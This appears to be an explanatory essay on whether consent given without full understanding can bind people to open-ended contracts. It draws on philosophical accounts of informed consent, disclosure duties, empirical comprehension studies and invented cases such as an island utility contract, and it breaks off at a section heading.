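# Whether consent given without full understanding can bind a party to an open-ended contract

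## What makes an agreement binding, and what makes one open-ended?

Consent, promises and contracts are the main ways in which people voluntarily change what they owe one another. People often accept terms they have not read or could not understand, although the standard picture of all three acts is of someone who knows what is on offer and accepts it. Some of those terms leave open what the signer will have to do, how long the arrangement will last, or even whom it binds. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have all asked when such an agreement is valid, and their answers depend a good deal on whether the signer's act was consent, a promise or a contract.

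### Consent, promise and contract

Consent gives permission. A hairdresser who cuts a stranger's hair uninvited wrongs the stranger, but does nothing wrong if the stranger has agreed. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this "permissive consent" and lists the questions philosophers ask about it, such as how informed, free and competent the consenting person must be. Saying "yes" does not always give permission, as when someone agrees at gunpoint. Consent is valid when it releases another person from a duty, so that an act that would have wronged the consenting person no longer does.

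People can usually withdraw consent, even for bad reasons. In an example from *Fickle consent* (Dougherty 2013), Bethany tells an acquaintance that he may cut across her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly decides that he stole her garden gnome. He may not cross, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later say that crossing would have been fine. Dougherty concludes that present refusal overrides past consent, unless the person refusing is not in a fit state of mind or is bound by a contract.

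Dougherty and Sun disagree about how far the first exception reaches. Dougherty thinks it plausible that a surgeon may carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs for it to stop. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, thinks the surgeon must stop, because pain and fear are good reasons for withdrawing consent and nobody can give up in advance the power to protect their own body. Sun makes no such claim about property. A gift is permission to take something for good, and the giver cannot later demand it back.

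Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, people who consent to the use of their personal data can withdraw that consent at any time. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's body of privacy regulators, explains that a person who consented with one click must be able to withdraw as easily. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) also presume that consent bundled into non-negotiable terms is not freely given. Contract law has no such presumption, so a click on "I agree" can form a contract for a photo-editing app and still fail as consent to location tracking.

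A person who makes a promise takes on a duty to someone else that the promisor cannot cancel alone. If Alfred promises to help a friend move house and then says he takes it back, he still has to turn up unless the friend releases him. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens, 2016) describes the recipient of a promise as the one who can release the promisor or hold him to it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), called this position a temporary authority over the promisor's will on one specific matter.

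That authority limits which reasons the promisor should consider. In Owens's example, someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend should not consider a more attractive invitation that arrives later, though a serious injury may justify staying at home. Hart went further and held that a person can have a real obligation to keep a promise and yet ought not to keep it because of the suffering it would cause. Showing that a promise is binding therefore does not establish that the promisor should keep it.

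The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines a contract as a promise, or set of promises, "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy". The usual remedy is money. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), a seller promises widgets for $4 to a buyer who could resell them for $10. If the seller fails to deliver and the buyer has not yet paid, the seller owes $6, the profit the buyer would have made. The seller generally owes this even if they took every care. Courts in common-law countries mostly do not enforce a promise that was not part of a bargain, such as a promise to collect a friend from the airport. They judge whether someone agreed by outward words and conduct, and disregard private reservations.

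Many contracts contain consents as well as promises. A lease obliges the tenant to pay and permits the tenant to live in the landlord's property. The landlord could ask an ordinary guest to leave at any moment but often cannot evict the tenant at will, which is an example of Dougherty's second exception. Because including a permission in a contract can remove the power to withdraw it, it matters whether the contract itself is valid.

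Lawyers have three words for contracts that are not:

- A **void** contract never binds anyone. If one person promises another money to commit a crime, neither can enforce anything.
- A **voidable** contract binds until the wronged party, or the party whom the law is protecting, cancels it. *Introduction to Contract Law*, a textbook chapter, gives the case of an adult who buys a car from a seventeen-year-old neighbour. The neighbour may call off the deal, return the money and recover the car. The adult has no such choice.
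- An **unenforceable** contract binds in principle, but no court will back it. Tom owes Pete money, and Pete waits so long that the legal time limit passes. Pete can no longer sue, although the debt revives if Tom makes a new promise to pay.

If a contract is voidable, a person who signed it without understanding can look at how things have turned out and keep the deal if it is a good one, but if the contract is void, that option doesn't exist because neither side has a deal to keep.

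### Why contracts are thought to bind

Legal scholars disagree about why courts should enforce contracts, and their theories have different implications for a signer who didn't understand the terms. On the promise view, which Charles Fried set out in *Contract as Promise* (1981), contracts bind because promises do. This view fits the $6 award well but the airport case badly. It also requires the signer to have promised something, and it is hard to say that a person who clicked a button without thinking did so. Randy Barnett bases contracts on consent instead, which may require less thought or understanding from the signer.

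The reliance view holds that if I lead you to count on me, I should not let you be harmed by doing so. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, its leading contemporary defender, adds that it is fair to enforce a promise only if the promisor had an adequate chance to avoid the burden and adequately understood the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the law imposes no such general condition. The law also does not always require reliance. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* (1990), the court held the seller of a business to its assurances about profits even though the buyer had looked into them and no longer believed them.

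Economists mostly justify enforcing contracts by its effect on welfare. Enforcement lets people trade and invest in reliance on each other's promises, and a rule of contract law is good if it makes people better off. Consent then matters largely as evidence that both sides expect to gain, and it is weak evidence when one side cannot tell what it is getting. *Contract as Exchange*, an article in the *California Law Review*, also judges contracts by their effects on people, but it values people's freedom to run their own lives above total wealth. It argues that buyers care about which goods they can get and hardly at all about the terms, so the law should keep markets open to everyone and protect people from ruinous losses. On that view, it is normal for signers not to know the small print, and the main concern is how its terms could harm them.

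### Four kinds of ignorance

"They didn't know what they were signing" can describe at least four situations, and they call for different cures.

The most common reason people lack full understanding of a contract is that they do not read the terms. Most written contracts today use standard terms, which one party writes in advance and offers to many others without negotiation. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, estimates put the share at 95% to 99%, and practically no one reads the terms before agreeing. Anyone can read them, but nobody has time to read them all.

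A person can also read every word of a contract and not understand it. A borrower may read a loan agreement twice and still be unable to work out what the interest formula will cost. The borrower then needs an explanation, an adviser or simpler terms, because more reading won't help.

Sometimes one party lacks facts that are not in the document but that the other party knows, as when a seller keeps quiet about a leaking roof. The solution is disclosure, which means telling the other party facts that bear on their decision, whether or not they then understand them. Fraud is a ground for undoing a contract, but mere silence often is not, because the law does not require parties to an ordinary commercial deal to reveal everything relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the line between fair and unfair silence as deeply contested.

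Finally, some facts are not available to anyone when a contract is signed. Bagchi (2023), in *Consent and Disagreement*, describes the case of Christopher Martorella, who agreed in November 2019 to buy a property. Closing was set for 16 March 2020, and the contract had no financing condition. The pandemic delayed the mortgage. The sellers allowed three more weeks, during which Martorella's wife, who had applied for the loan, was hospitalized with COVID-19. The sellers would not wait longer without a larger deposit. Martorella refused, missed the closing, sued to get the deposit back and lost more than $180,000. Both sides could read the contract and neither had hidden anything, but they disagreed about whether a promise to buy covered a situation nobody had considered.

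The unknown facts may also be about the person consenting. Sun imagines a designer who asks you to agree today to wear a particular dress, unaltered, at a gala in a year. Even if you learn everything about the dress, you cannot know whether you will be pregnant by then or will have come to dislike the style, and the designer cannot tell you, however candid they are.

Similar cases arise when one party knows a fact but cannot explain it to the other. An engineer may be able to predict how a machine will behave only by using mathematics that takes years to learn. The engineer is hiding nothing, and the customer is in much the same position as if nobody knew. But the customer may be unable to tell whether the engineer really can't explain it or is using that as an excuse.

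### Three kinds of openness

How open-ended an agreement is depends on what it settles, which is separate from a party's ignorance when signing. Ignorance and openness often occur together, but each can occur without the other. A borrower can be baffled by a loan that fixes every payment for thirty years, while the promise "I'll do whatever you ask this afternoon" is perfectly clear but leaves nearly everything to be decided.

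An open-ended contract leaves unsettled what the parties must do, for how long, or whom it binds. Leaving open what they must do is common and mostly harmless. Someone who promises to help a friend move, for example, may carry boxes or pay a removal firm. When a contract for goods names no price, American courts can supply the market price, and in *Corthell v. Summit Thread Co.* (1933) the court worked out what an employer owed after promising an employee "reasonable recognition" for inventions. In such cases a judge can rely on a market or a standard of what is reasonable. Openness is more of a concern when the contract lets one of the parties decide.

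An agreement is open-ended in duration when no date or event ends the duty. Alfred's promise to help with the move ends once the furniture is in. A promise to help "whenever you need me" might last for life, so the person who makes it is guessing about their circumstances decades ahead.

Openness of persons is the oddest of the three, because promises normally apply only to the people who make and receive them. Hart held that the rights and duties a promise creates belong only to those parties. Similarly, in Dougherty's example, Alfred cannot make a promise that puts Bethany under an obligation. An agreement meant to bind people who come later therefore needs further justification.

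### The island contract

An invented case brings these problems together. Four hundred adults live on an island and need water and electricity. They hire a company whose machines only its own engineers understand. All four hundred are of sound mind, nobody threatens them, and all of them sign, some after reading the document and some without. It has four clauses:

1. The company will run the island's water and power by whatever method it thinks best, and may change these terms.
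2. The islanders give up all claims against the company for harm, known or unknown.
3. This contract has no end date.
4. This contract binds the islanders' descendants.

Clause 1 is open in content in two ways, because it lets the company choose the method and also change the terms. An islander who studied the document carefully might find different terms in force a year later, perhaps announced in a notice that nobody reads. The wording is easy enough to understand, but the islanders cannot grasp what the company will be doing with their water, and an honest engineer might be unable to tell them.

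Agreeing to Clause 2 is closer to giving consent than to making a promise, since the islanders give up a protection but take on no task. The clause's last three words cover two kinds of ignorance. A "known" harm may be known only to the company, in which case the islanders are signing away claims over facts the company has kept from them. An "unknown" harm is one that nobody could have described to them when they signed.

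Clause 3 is open in duration. The islanders are in the position of Sun's gala guest, but without a fixed date. They cannot know what they will want from the company in thirty years, or whether anyone on the island will still remember how to manage without it.

Clause 4 is open-ended about whom it covers. None of the descendants has read the contract, agreed to it or had it explained to them, and nobody can know how many descendants there will be.

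## How much must a person understand for consent to count?

Philosophers have worked on this question mostly in medicine, where people regularly agree to procedures that only the doctor or researcher understands well. The Nuremberg Code, which a military tribunal issued in 1947 in response to Nazi experiments, calls for research subjects to understand enough to make an "enlightened decision". Later codes are more detailed. One lists 26 items that researchers must explain to everyone they recruit, and tells them to make sure the recruits have understood. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), call it the standard view that consent is invalid unless the participant understands everything the researcher has to disclose.

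Consent cannot require complete understanding, because nobody knows everything about, for example, an experimental vaccine that is still being tested. But a person who understands nothing about a request has not consented to it. In an example from Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), Daria asks Ezra whether she may kiss him, and he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. His "yes" gives her no permission. The dispute is over how much understanding between these extremes is enough.

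### Autonomy, communication and a bare minimum

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that consent requires substantial understanding. They treat consent as an autonomous act by which a patient authorises a professional to go ahead, so someone who badly misunderstands an operation has not really authorised it. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), takes this requirement to cover the nature of the act, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. The source of the understanding doesn't matter, so a surgeon who needs an operation she performs every week may require no explanation.

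The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a problem case for this account, in which a patient refuses a safe operation because of a simple factual mistake and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is not autonomous by Faden and Beauchamp's standard, yet doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. It seems right to reply that refusing takes less understanding than permitting does, but then something other than his autonomous choice is protecting him.

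Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill doubt that consent is mainly about autonomy. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they describe it as a way of waiving particular rights, so that a surgeon may do what would otherwise breach the patient's bodily integrity or privacy. This requires the doctor and the patient to communicate. Dougherty reads them as requiring a meeting of minds, in which the patient takes in everything the doctor must disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds a less demanding argument in their book, that deterring abuse and restoring trust may require only that patients have ready access to the facts about risk in case they come to suspect something. It isn't obvious how to reconcile this argument with a requirement that patients take in everything disclosed.

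Millum and Bromwich keep the idea that consent involves communication, but they require less to be communicated. On their account, a person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The first two conditions are easy to meet, since most adults know that signing a form means agreeing to it. Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying what counts as understanding what one is consenting to.

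### What counts as knowing what you agreed to

Any act can be accurately described in endless ways. A nurse who draws blood is doing something to a patient's body, moving a steel cylinder north-north-east at three kilometres an hour, and collecting cells for a laboratory at some risk of bruising. The patient can't be expected to know every accurate description, and "doing something to your body" is plainly too vague for consent.

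Millum and Bromwich choose between the descriptions by asking what consent is for. Valid consent changes what one person may do to another, usually in a narrow way. A patient who lets his doctor draw blood has not given her permission to hug him, or anyone else permission to draw his blood. He therefore has to understand only what she is asking permission to do to him. If he thinks she wants to "draw" his blood by sketching it on paper, she has no permission to pierce his skin. But Ezra can validly consent to sex for the first time without knowing what it will feel like, because he knows how and where Daria proposes to touch him.

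They test this on a harder case they call Big Needle. Dr Al-Bishi wants to take a sample of Vincent's arm muscle. She offers to show him the equipment, and the consent form describes the needle accurately, but Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. He imagines the thin hypodermic needle used for blood tests, but the doctor means a much wider gun needle. Vincent would have refused if he had known. She asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm, and he says yes.

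It would be too strict to demand that both of them picture the same object. If Freya texts Massimo that she is outside in her car, he has understood her even if he imagines a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. It would be too lax to say that Vincent has agreed to anything he would call a needle, because that includes the needle of a gramophone. Millum and Bromwich turn to the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. In a clinic, "needle" conveys "medical needle" without anyone saying so. What counts is the overlap between what the doctor was trying to convey and what Vincent took her to be conveying, and the result varies with each:

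| What the doctor meant | What Vincent took her to mean | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | Any medical needle | The gun needle |
| Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A gun needle | A hypodermic needle | Nothing |

The doctor can't tell whether Vincent's consent is valid. If she has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, she may do nothing wrong by going ahead, even if his consent is invalid. Some philosophers conclude that validity hardly matters and that we should ask only whether she acted permissibly. Millum and Bromwich respond with an example in which someone asks to keep your lawn blower, but you hear "lawn mower" and say yes. The person who takes the blower is blameless, but you have grounds to ask for it back because your consent was invalid.

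The island company's first clause lets it supply water and power "by whatever method it thinks best". If the company meant any method at all, but the islanders took the words to cover the usual methods of running a waterworks, then on this account the islanders have permitted only the usual methods. They can permit those without knowing how they work.

Agreeing to a broad category raises a further problem. Dougherty imagines that Taylor asks Cameron's permission to spring a surprise without saying what it will be. Cameron agrees, seemingly consenting without even a rough description of the act. One reply is that Cameron has an unspoken sense of what a surprise might include, which is why a punch in the face would not be covered. But suppose Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl up by themselves, something Cameron didn't know was possible. Either Cameron has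 consented to something that never crossed their mind, or they have merely shown that they want a new experience, and that alone makes the act permissible. Dougherty leans towards requiring a rough description but thinks the matter is finely balanced. A company that may invent new methods after the contract is signed would rely on the same kind of agreement.

### Unknown risks and hidden ones

The conditions so far don't require Vincent to know the risks of a biopsy, but many philosophers would add that requirement. David Wendler and Christine Grady hold that people must understand the facts that bear on their interests, and Faden and Beauchamp include the facts that would affect their decision. Millum and Bromwich test both ideas on the case of Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and whose oncologist offers him an experimental injection.

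Millum and Bromwich compare two cases in which Miguel agrees to an injection. In Unknown Risk, the oncologist tells him about risks A and B and adds that there may be others. The injection also carries risks C and D, which no scientist has thought of. In Undisclosed Known Risk, the oncologist knows about A, B and C but tells him only about A and B. Millum and Bromwich think his consent is valid when nobody knew about C and invalid when the oncologist hid it, and it is hard to disagree.

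Explaining why is difficult. If Miguel must understand every fact that affects his interests or would change his mind, his consent also fails in Unknown Risk, and so does everyone's consent to every new drug. Defenders of the requirement can limit it to facts that the oncologist knows. They then get the right verdicts but lose their reason for them, because Miguel understands the same things in both cases and C is equally dangerous in both, so he is equally able to protect himself.

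The difference is the oncologist's conduct. By withholding C, she decided which facts Miguel could weigh and so took partial control of a decision that was his to make. Millum and Bromwich conclude that withholding information invalidates consent through illegitimate control, much as a threat does, and that Miguel's ignorance is not itself the problem. If he had already read about C elsewhere, her attempt to control him would have failed. She would have disrespected him, but his consent would still be valid.

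A kind motive does not justify withholding information that would affect a person's decision to consent. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) discusses a 1963 experiment in which researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to see how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The researchers told the patients that it was a skin test for immunity and that a lump would appear and go away. They left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause pointless alarm. The fact that they expected alarm is good evidence that the word would have affected the patients' decisions, and therefore that they should have used it.

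By 2021 the idea had become a test under which a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the person's decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. If Miguel is terrified of beards, his oncologist need not tell him that the lead investigator has one when she has no reason to suspect his fear. She must also present the facts in a form he can use. Millum and Bromwich point out that explaining risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish is as bad as not disclosing them.

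On this account, an expert's ignorance of her own subject doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. A researcher who has stopped reading the journals may miss a risk that all her colleagues know about. She can't withhold what she doesn't know, so she controls nobody. Bromwich and Millum accept that the participant's consent may be valid, though they say she has broken a separate professional duty to keep up. Her ignorance counts as control only if she deliberately avoids finding out. On the island, the residents' consent could still be valid if the company was careless about its machines, but not if it kept what it knew secret.

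Admitting the secrecy would not excuse the company either. Bromwich and Millum imagine a researcher who takes money to keep a drug's risks confidential, then tells participants that she has promised not to discuss those risks. In their view, she had no right to make that promise because she already owed participants the information. They do allow a researcher to withhold some private information, such as details of a colleague's marriage, provided she says that she is holding something back.

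### A duty to help people choose

Dougherty also looks at what the other party did, but he thinks "control" is too narrow a word for what can go wrong. He starts from Scanlon's example of officials who dig up hazardous waste in order to move it, and a pedestrian who is injured while taking a short cut across the site. The pedestrian chose to go in, but whether that choice excuses the officials depends not only on the pedestrian's state of mind but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable steps to limit the danger, and warned people.

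Dougherty draws from this what he calls the Facilitative Duty Principle. If one person breaks a duty to help another decide, and the breach explains what the other chose, the first person cannot use that choice to justify interfering with the other's body or property. So a surgeon who never mentions that removing the prostate causes sterility cannot rely on the signature of a patient who was unwilling to become sterile. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient a sedative that dulls worry about risk cannot rely on the patient's agreement to an operation if the doctor obtains it while the sedative is working.

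David H (2022), in comments on a University at Buffalo website, objected that this conclusion is hasty, since public officials may have duties to disclose that private doctors lack. The objection seems weak for doctors, because they have professional duties of their own. It is stronger for commercial sellers. Debates about fair and unfair silence in business are about whether a company owes its customers any help in deciding, and the principle alone does not settle that.

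Dougherty objects that the control account doesn't cover cases of laziness. A researcher who doesn't hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them fails her participants, but she is hardly controlling them. A professor who writes a sloppy course description influences which students enrol, and they can fairly complain even though he wasn't trying to influence their choices.

The two accounts also disagree about a researcher who has stopped reading the journals. Dougherty's duty to disclose covers whatever a person can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a radium enema in 1900 could not have warned of dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who gave it in 2000 without warning of them would not have valid consent. By the same reasoning, a negligently ignorant expert breaks the duty, and the consent is invalid if her warning would have changed the decision.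 This seems the better result, because otherwise an expert could get valid consent more easily by knowing less.

The duty to disclose requires only reasonable steps, so a person who chooses not to read a readable information sheet is responsible for what they miss, at least for some facts. How far this applies to standard terms is a separate question. Some duties to disclose have nothing to do with helping anyone consent. In Dougherty's example, a politician illegally conceals a donation and then accepts a dinner invitation from a neighbour who would never have offered it had they known. The politician has wronged the public, but the neighbour's consent to the visit is still valid, so he isn't trespassing.

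A larger disagreement is over whether consent ever requires understanding the risks. Dougherty separates a bare description of an act, such as "a needle in your arm", from its context, which includes its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Millum and Bromwich require people to understand only the bare description. Dougherty is tentative about requiring even that, but more confident that people must understand the major risks and the alternatives. His reason is what he calls the Absolute Position Principle, under which a person can be too badly placed to choose even when nobody has failed them.

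Millum and Bromwich would often stop the same procedures, but for a different reason. They describe Billy, who is joining a trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window and asks no questions. He may know enough for valid consent. Even so, researchers have a duty of care to help people decide well, and this duty grows with the stakes, so enrolling him may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a doctor who finds that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should explain it again, even when the original explanation was excellent and nobody could suspect fraud. Millum and Bromwich can reply that the doctor should do so because of the same duty of care.

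That works well for doctors but leaves a gap outside medicine, because this duty of care comes with a profession, and a company selling water may owe its customers nothing similar. Dougherty thinks consent is valid only if the person understands the main risks. If so, this requirement protects the islanders even if the company has no professional duty to them.

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published Millum and Bromwich's 2021 article with a set of commentaries. In *The Grounds of the Disclosure Requirement for Informed Consent* (2021), Dougherty praised the article but gave a competing account of the basis of the duty to disclose. Gopal Sreenivasan, who contributed *Varieties of Minimalism about Informed Consent* (2021), had long agreed that participants need not understand everything they are told. He had argued in 2003 that once independent reviewers find a trial's balance of risk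 and direct benefit favourable, an ignorant decision to join should be treated the same as an ignorant decision to stay out. Millum and Bromwich object that this works only where somebody else has already protected the participant, so it gives no guidance when a trial poses a net risk.

Sreenivasan also has an argument that doesn't depend on outside reviewers. A University of Oxford seminar recording, *Waiver or Understanding*, presents it as a dilemma for those who base consent on autonomy. Many of them accept that a patient may decline to hear the details and still consent. If so, understanding the details can't be necessary for consent. Bromwich and Millum replied to the commentators later that year in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries on "Informed Consent"* (2021). *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR* (2026) applies their control test to doctors who choose their words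 selectively when asking patients to forgo resuscitation, and warns that too much selectivity may undermine consent even when the doctor means to act in the patient's interests.

### What patients and research participants understand

If valid consent requires a good understanding of what researchers disclose, much medical research may lack it. In a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, which Millum and Bromwich cite, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study was already proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Some 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

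In their review *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) searched two large databases for studies of what patients comprehend, and describe that comprehension as limited. *Informed consent and risk communication challenges in antimicrobial clinical trials* (2024), also a review, found that some patients believed there was little or no risk, or that researchers should already know the risks, while others overestimated the benefit.

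More information seems to improve understanding a little. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (2021) includes a 1998 systematic review of 14 studies, which linked fuller information with greater awareness of the alternatives and of the right to withdraw. The review also found that people who had more information and more time to reflect tended to agree less often. This finding matters for Dougherty's principle, which applies only where a failure to inform explains the choice.

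Some results are much better. In a 2026 Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, participants who worked through a standardised consent scenario scored 6.81 out of 8 on average. But the questions were specific to that study and had no tested pass mark. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* (2017) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of "understanding", which makes studies difficult to compare. Participants' own reports are limited evidence too. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (2021) found that participants overwhelmingly said they had understood their trial, but it questions whether they had. A questionnaire given months later may instead underestimate what participants understood when they consented, because they may have forgotten some of it.

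The editorial *Informed Consent*, by Wieten, Blythe and Magnus, describes a national online survey in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt randomly gave people either a simplified or a traditional consent form for a biobank, which stores human samples for research. A panel of experts had agreed, by majorities of at least 70%, on the facts a person must understand to give valid consent. A third of the potential participants still missed some of those facts after reviewing them and retaking the test. When the experts saw this, many wavered, and on several items more than 30% of them would not exclude people who had failed to understand.

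Findings like these mean that invalid consent is common by Faden and Beauchamp's standard, or by Manson and O'Neill's as Dougherty reads it. Bromwich (2014) treats that as a reason to revisit the standard view, which would imply that many otherwise unproblematic trials are unethical. This argument is stronger the more confident we are that those trials are ethical. A defender of the standard view could reply that researchers have grown used to a bad practice, and that this is why some experts relax their own criteria when they see the results.

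Millum and Bromwich think the number of invalid consents may be quite small, because a patient who wrongly believes a drug is proven can still know that a nurse is going to inject it. But they still hold researchers responsible for poor explanations. Consent forms are often long and hard to read, and they look like the terms and conditions that people accept without reading, so it is unreasonable to expect people to pay closer attention to them. Researchers also now know a good deal about which explanations fail. If they keep using those when better ones are available, they risk exerting the illegitimate control that makes consent invalid.

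For Dougherty, whether consent counts depends on which facts people missed. Consent can be valid even if someone failed to notice who funded a study, but failing to grasp a major risk may invalidate it. It may also matter whether people know that they have missed something. *All you Need is Trust* (2023), a study of genomic research in Colombo, Sri Lanka, found that some participants agreed knowing that they did not fully understand, while others joined with a firm but mistaken idea of how they would benefit. The first group can plausibly take responsibility for some of what they missed. This is much harder to say of people who thought they had understood, and a comprehension score doesn't distinguish the two groups.

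## Can a person accept risks that nobody can explain to them?

Even after a good explanation, a patient may not understand a risk. They may have declined to listen or tried and failed to follow, and sometimes the doctor doesn't know the answer either. These gaps can't always invalidate consent, but if they never did, requiring a signature would do little to protect people.

### Ignorance a person can answer for

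Dougherty offers two principles for people who haven't taken in what they were told. Under one, the Voluntary Ignorance Principle, one party must disclose certain facts, but the other may choose not to learn them without invalidating their own consent. Suppose the officials who dug up the hazardous waste had put up a sign that began "Warning" and then described the danger. A pedestrian who read only "Warning" before taking the short cut couldn't blame the officials for her ignorance of the danger. Dougherty says much the same of people who tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions, provided the terms are of reasonable length, which many are not.

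The Assumed Risk Principle applies to people who try to understand and fail. If the other party has taken all reasonable steps to explain, the person can decide to go ahead anyway and accept the risks of not understanding. What counts as reasonable depends on what the other party can tell about the person's understanding. Handing out a leaflet may be enough for a researcher at first, but once someone says they can't follow it, the researcher may have to go through it with them.

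An obvious objection is that when people accept a risk, they normally know what it is. A rugby player knows about concussion and plays anyway. A novice scuba diver who doesn't know that pressure rises with depth can't have in mind the injuries that pressure causes, so it is hard to see how the diver could accept the risk of them.

Dougherty replies that a person can know that a danger exists, and roughly how likely and how bad it is, without knowing what it is. A surgeon who can't make a patient understand an operation's side effects can still make clear that there is a large chance of minor ones. Similarly, an instructor could tell the diver that going deep carries a small chance of serious injury without explaining the physiology.

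This reply seems right, but it depends on somebody knowing the size of the risk and on the person accepting it having reason to believe them. An estimate is easier to pass on than an explanation, but harder for a layperson to check. When nobody has measured the risk, an honest expert can say only that it is new and that nobody knows how bad it could be. It is harder to say whether a person can accept a risk on those terms.

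### The refugee's thumbs-up

The Assumed Risk Principle applies only to some facts. To find out which ones a person can't do without, Dougherty uses a case called No Shared Language, in which a refugee lies trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic has three options:

- Move the refugee now, with a 50% risk of paralysis.
- Wait for engineers, who could carry out the rescue safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee.
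- Prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot.

A medic and a refugee have no language in common. The medic uses gestures to convey the idea of moving the refugee, but not the risk of paralysis or the other options. The refugee gives a thumbs-up.

The medic has done everything possible to help the refugee decide, so the Facilitative Duty Principle doesn't rule this consent out. Dougherty still thinks the thumbs-up can't justify moving the refugee, who doesn't know that being moved could cause paralysis or that there is any alternative. He relies on the Absolute Position Principle: if you know that someone made a choice because they were too badly placed to make it, you can't use that choice to justify interfering with their body or property, even if you couldn't have improved their position. For example, a doctor who watches a patient sign a form at gunpoint can't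 rely on the signature, even if the doctor can't disarm the gunman.

How well placed a person must be to consent depends on the choice. Someone may be sober enough to consent to a roller coaster ride but too drunk to consent to a tattoo. Dougherty sets the level by asking what consent is for. Our rights protect us from other people, and consent lets us relax that protection when we want to do something worthwhile with them. Requiring too little understanding would weaken the protection, while requiring too much would make us miss out on things like surgery. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't give an exact level.

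The medic can't just walk away, because doing nothing carries a 10% risk of death. Dougherty compares the case with John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to step onto a bridge that will collapse. You may hold them back if there is no time to ask. In both cases the rescuer can't get valid consent, so they have to act in the other person's best interests, which plausibly include what that person values as well as their health. The medic might still decide to move the refugee, but would have to defend that as the best option and couldn't use the gesture to shift responsibility to the refugee.

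Dougherty thinks a thumbs-down could make moving the refugee harder to justify, although the refugee would understand no more than before. He also imagines a person too drunk to give valid consent to anti-nausea medicine. Medical staff might be allowed to give the medicine on request, for the person's own good, but that doesn't mean they could force it on someone who refused.

The best explanation for this asymmetry is that consent removes a protection, while refusal leaves it in place. This also explains the case of the patient in the previous section who refused a safe operation because of a factual mistake. His right over his own body protects him, whether or not his decision was autonomous.

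In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that people who lack the mental capacity to choose their care arrangements can still consent to being confined if they have a basic awareness of how they live and express contentment with it. Merely failing to object isn't enough. Wells (2026), in *Contentment is not consent*, draws on the refugee case to argue that the court mistook contentment for consent. A resident may love the garden and the staff without knowing that the door is locked.

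The court's strongest argument is that these residents have meaningful views about their own lives, which others should respect. Wells agrees, but thinks those views should count in deciding what is best for the resident. The medic could likewise treat the thumbs-up as evidence of what the refugee wants. Wells adds that consent to an ongoing situation has to continue, so the person must be able to keep understanding the situation and to change their mind, which takes more than signing once. Wells also says that refusal requires no capacity at all, whereas Dougherty thinks a person can be too drunk even to refuse, though that takes more drink than being too drunk to consent.

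The refugee case is awkward for the minimal view that Millum and Bromwich defend. The refugee knows that they are giving permission, how to give it, and that the medic wants to move them, which on this view should be enough for valid consent. A professional duty of care would still forbid the medic from choosing a bad option. But suppose the rescuer is a passer-by who has no such duty, knows about the risk of paralysis, and gets the same thumbs-up. The gesture hardly seems to give the passer-by permission to take that risk. Defenders of the view would have to say that strangers also owe one another a good deal of care, at least when the stakes are this high.

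### What a surprise can include

The refugee knew what the medic was proposing to do, but people sometimes agree to things without knowing even that. In one of Dougherty's examples, a nurse tells a patient that a doctor will pass a tube down their throat and take cells from their stomach. The patient is sure the nurse is mistaken and the tube will carry a camera, like last time, but says either is fine. The nurse was right, and the patient has validly consented to the biopsy despite not believing it would happen, because they could conceive of both procedures and agreed to both.

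So one permission can cover several possible acts, and the person giving it needn't know which will happen. Taylor's surprise for Cameron, from the previous section, is an extreme case of this, because Cameron couldn't have conceived of the trick with the forearm tendon.

Dougherty mentions a position that would allow the tendon trick and still set a limit. Perhaps Cameron can consent to a surprise without knowing what kind of act it will be, provided Cameron knows about any risk of harm. This position is attractive because it sets the limit where people have the most to lose.

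The other possible justification is Cameron's wish for a new experience. This is a weaker basis for an open-ended permission, because Taylor could be wrong about what Cameron wants.

### Choices that change the chooser

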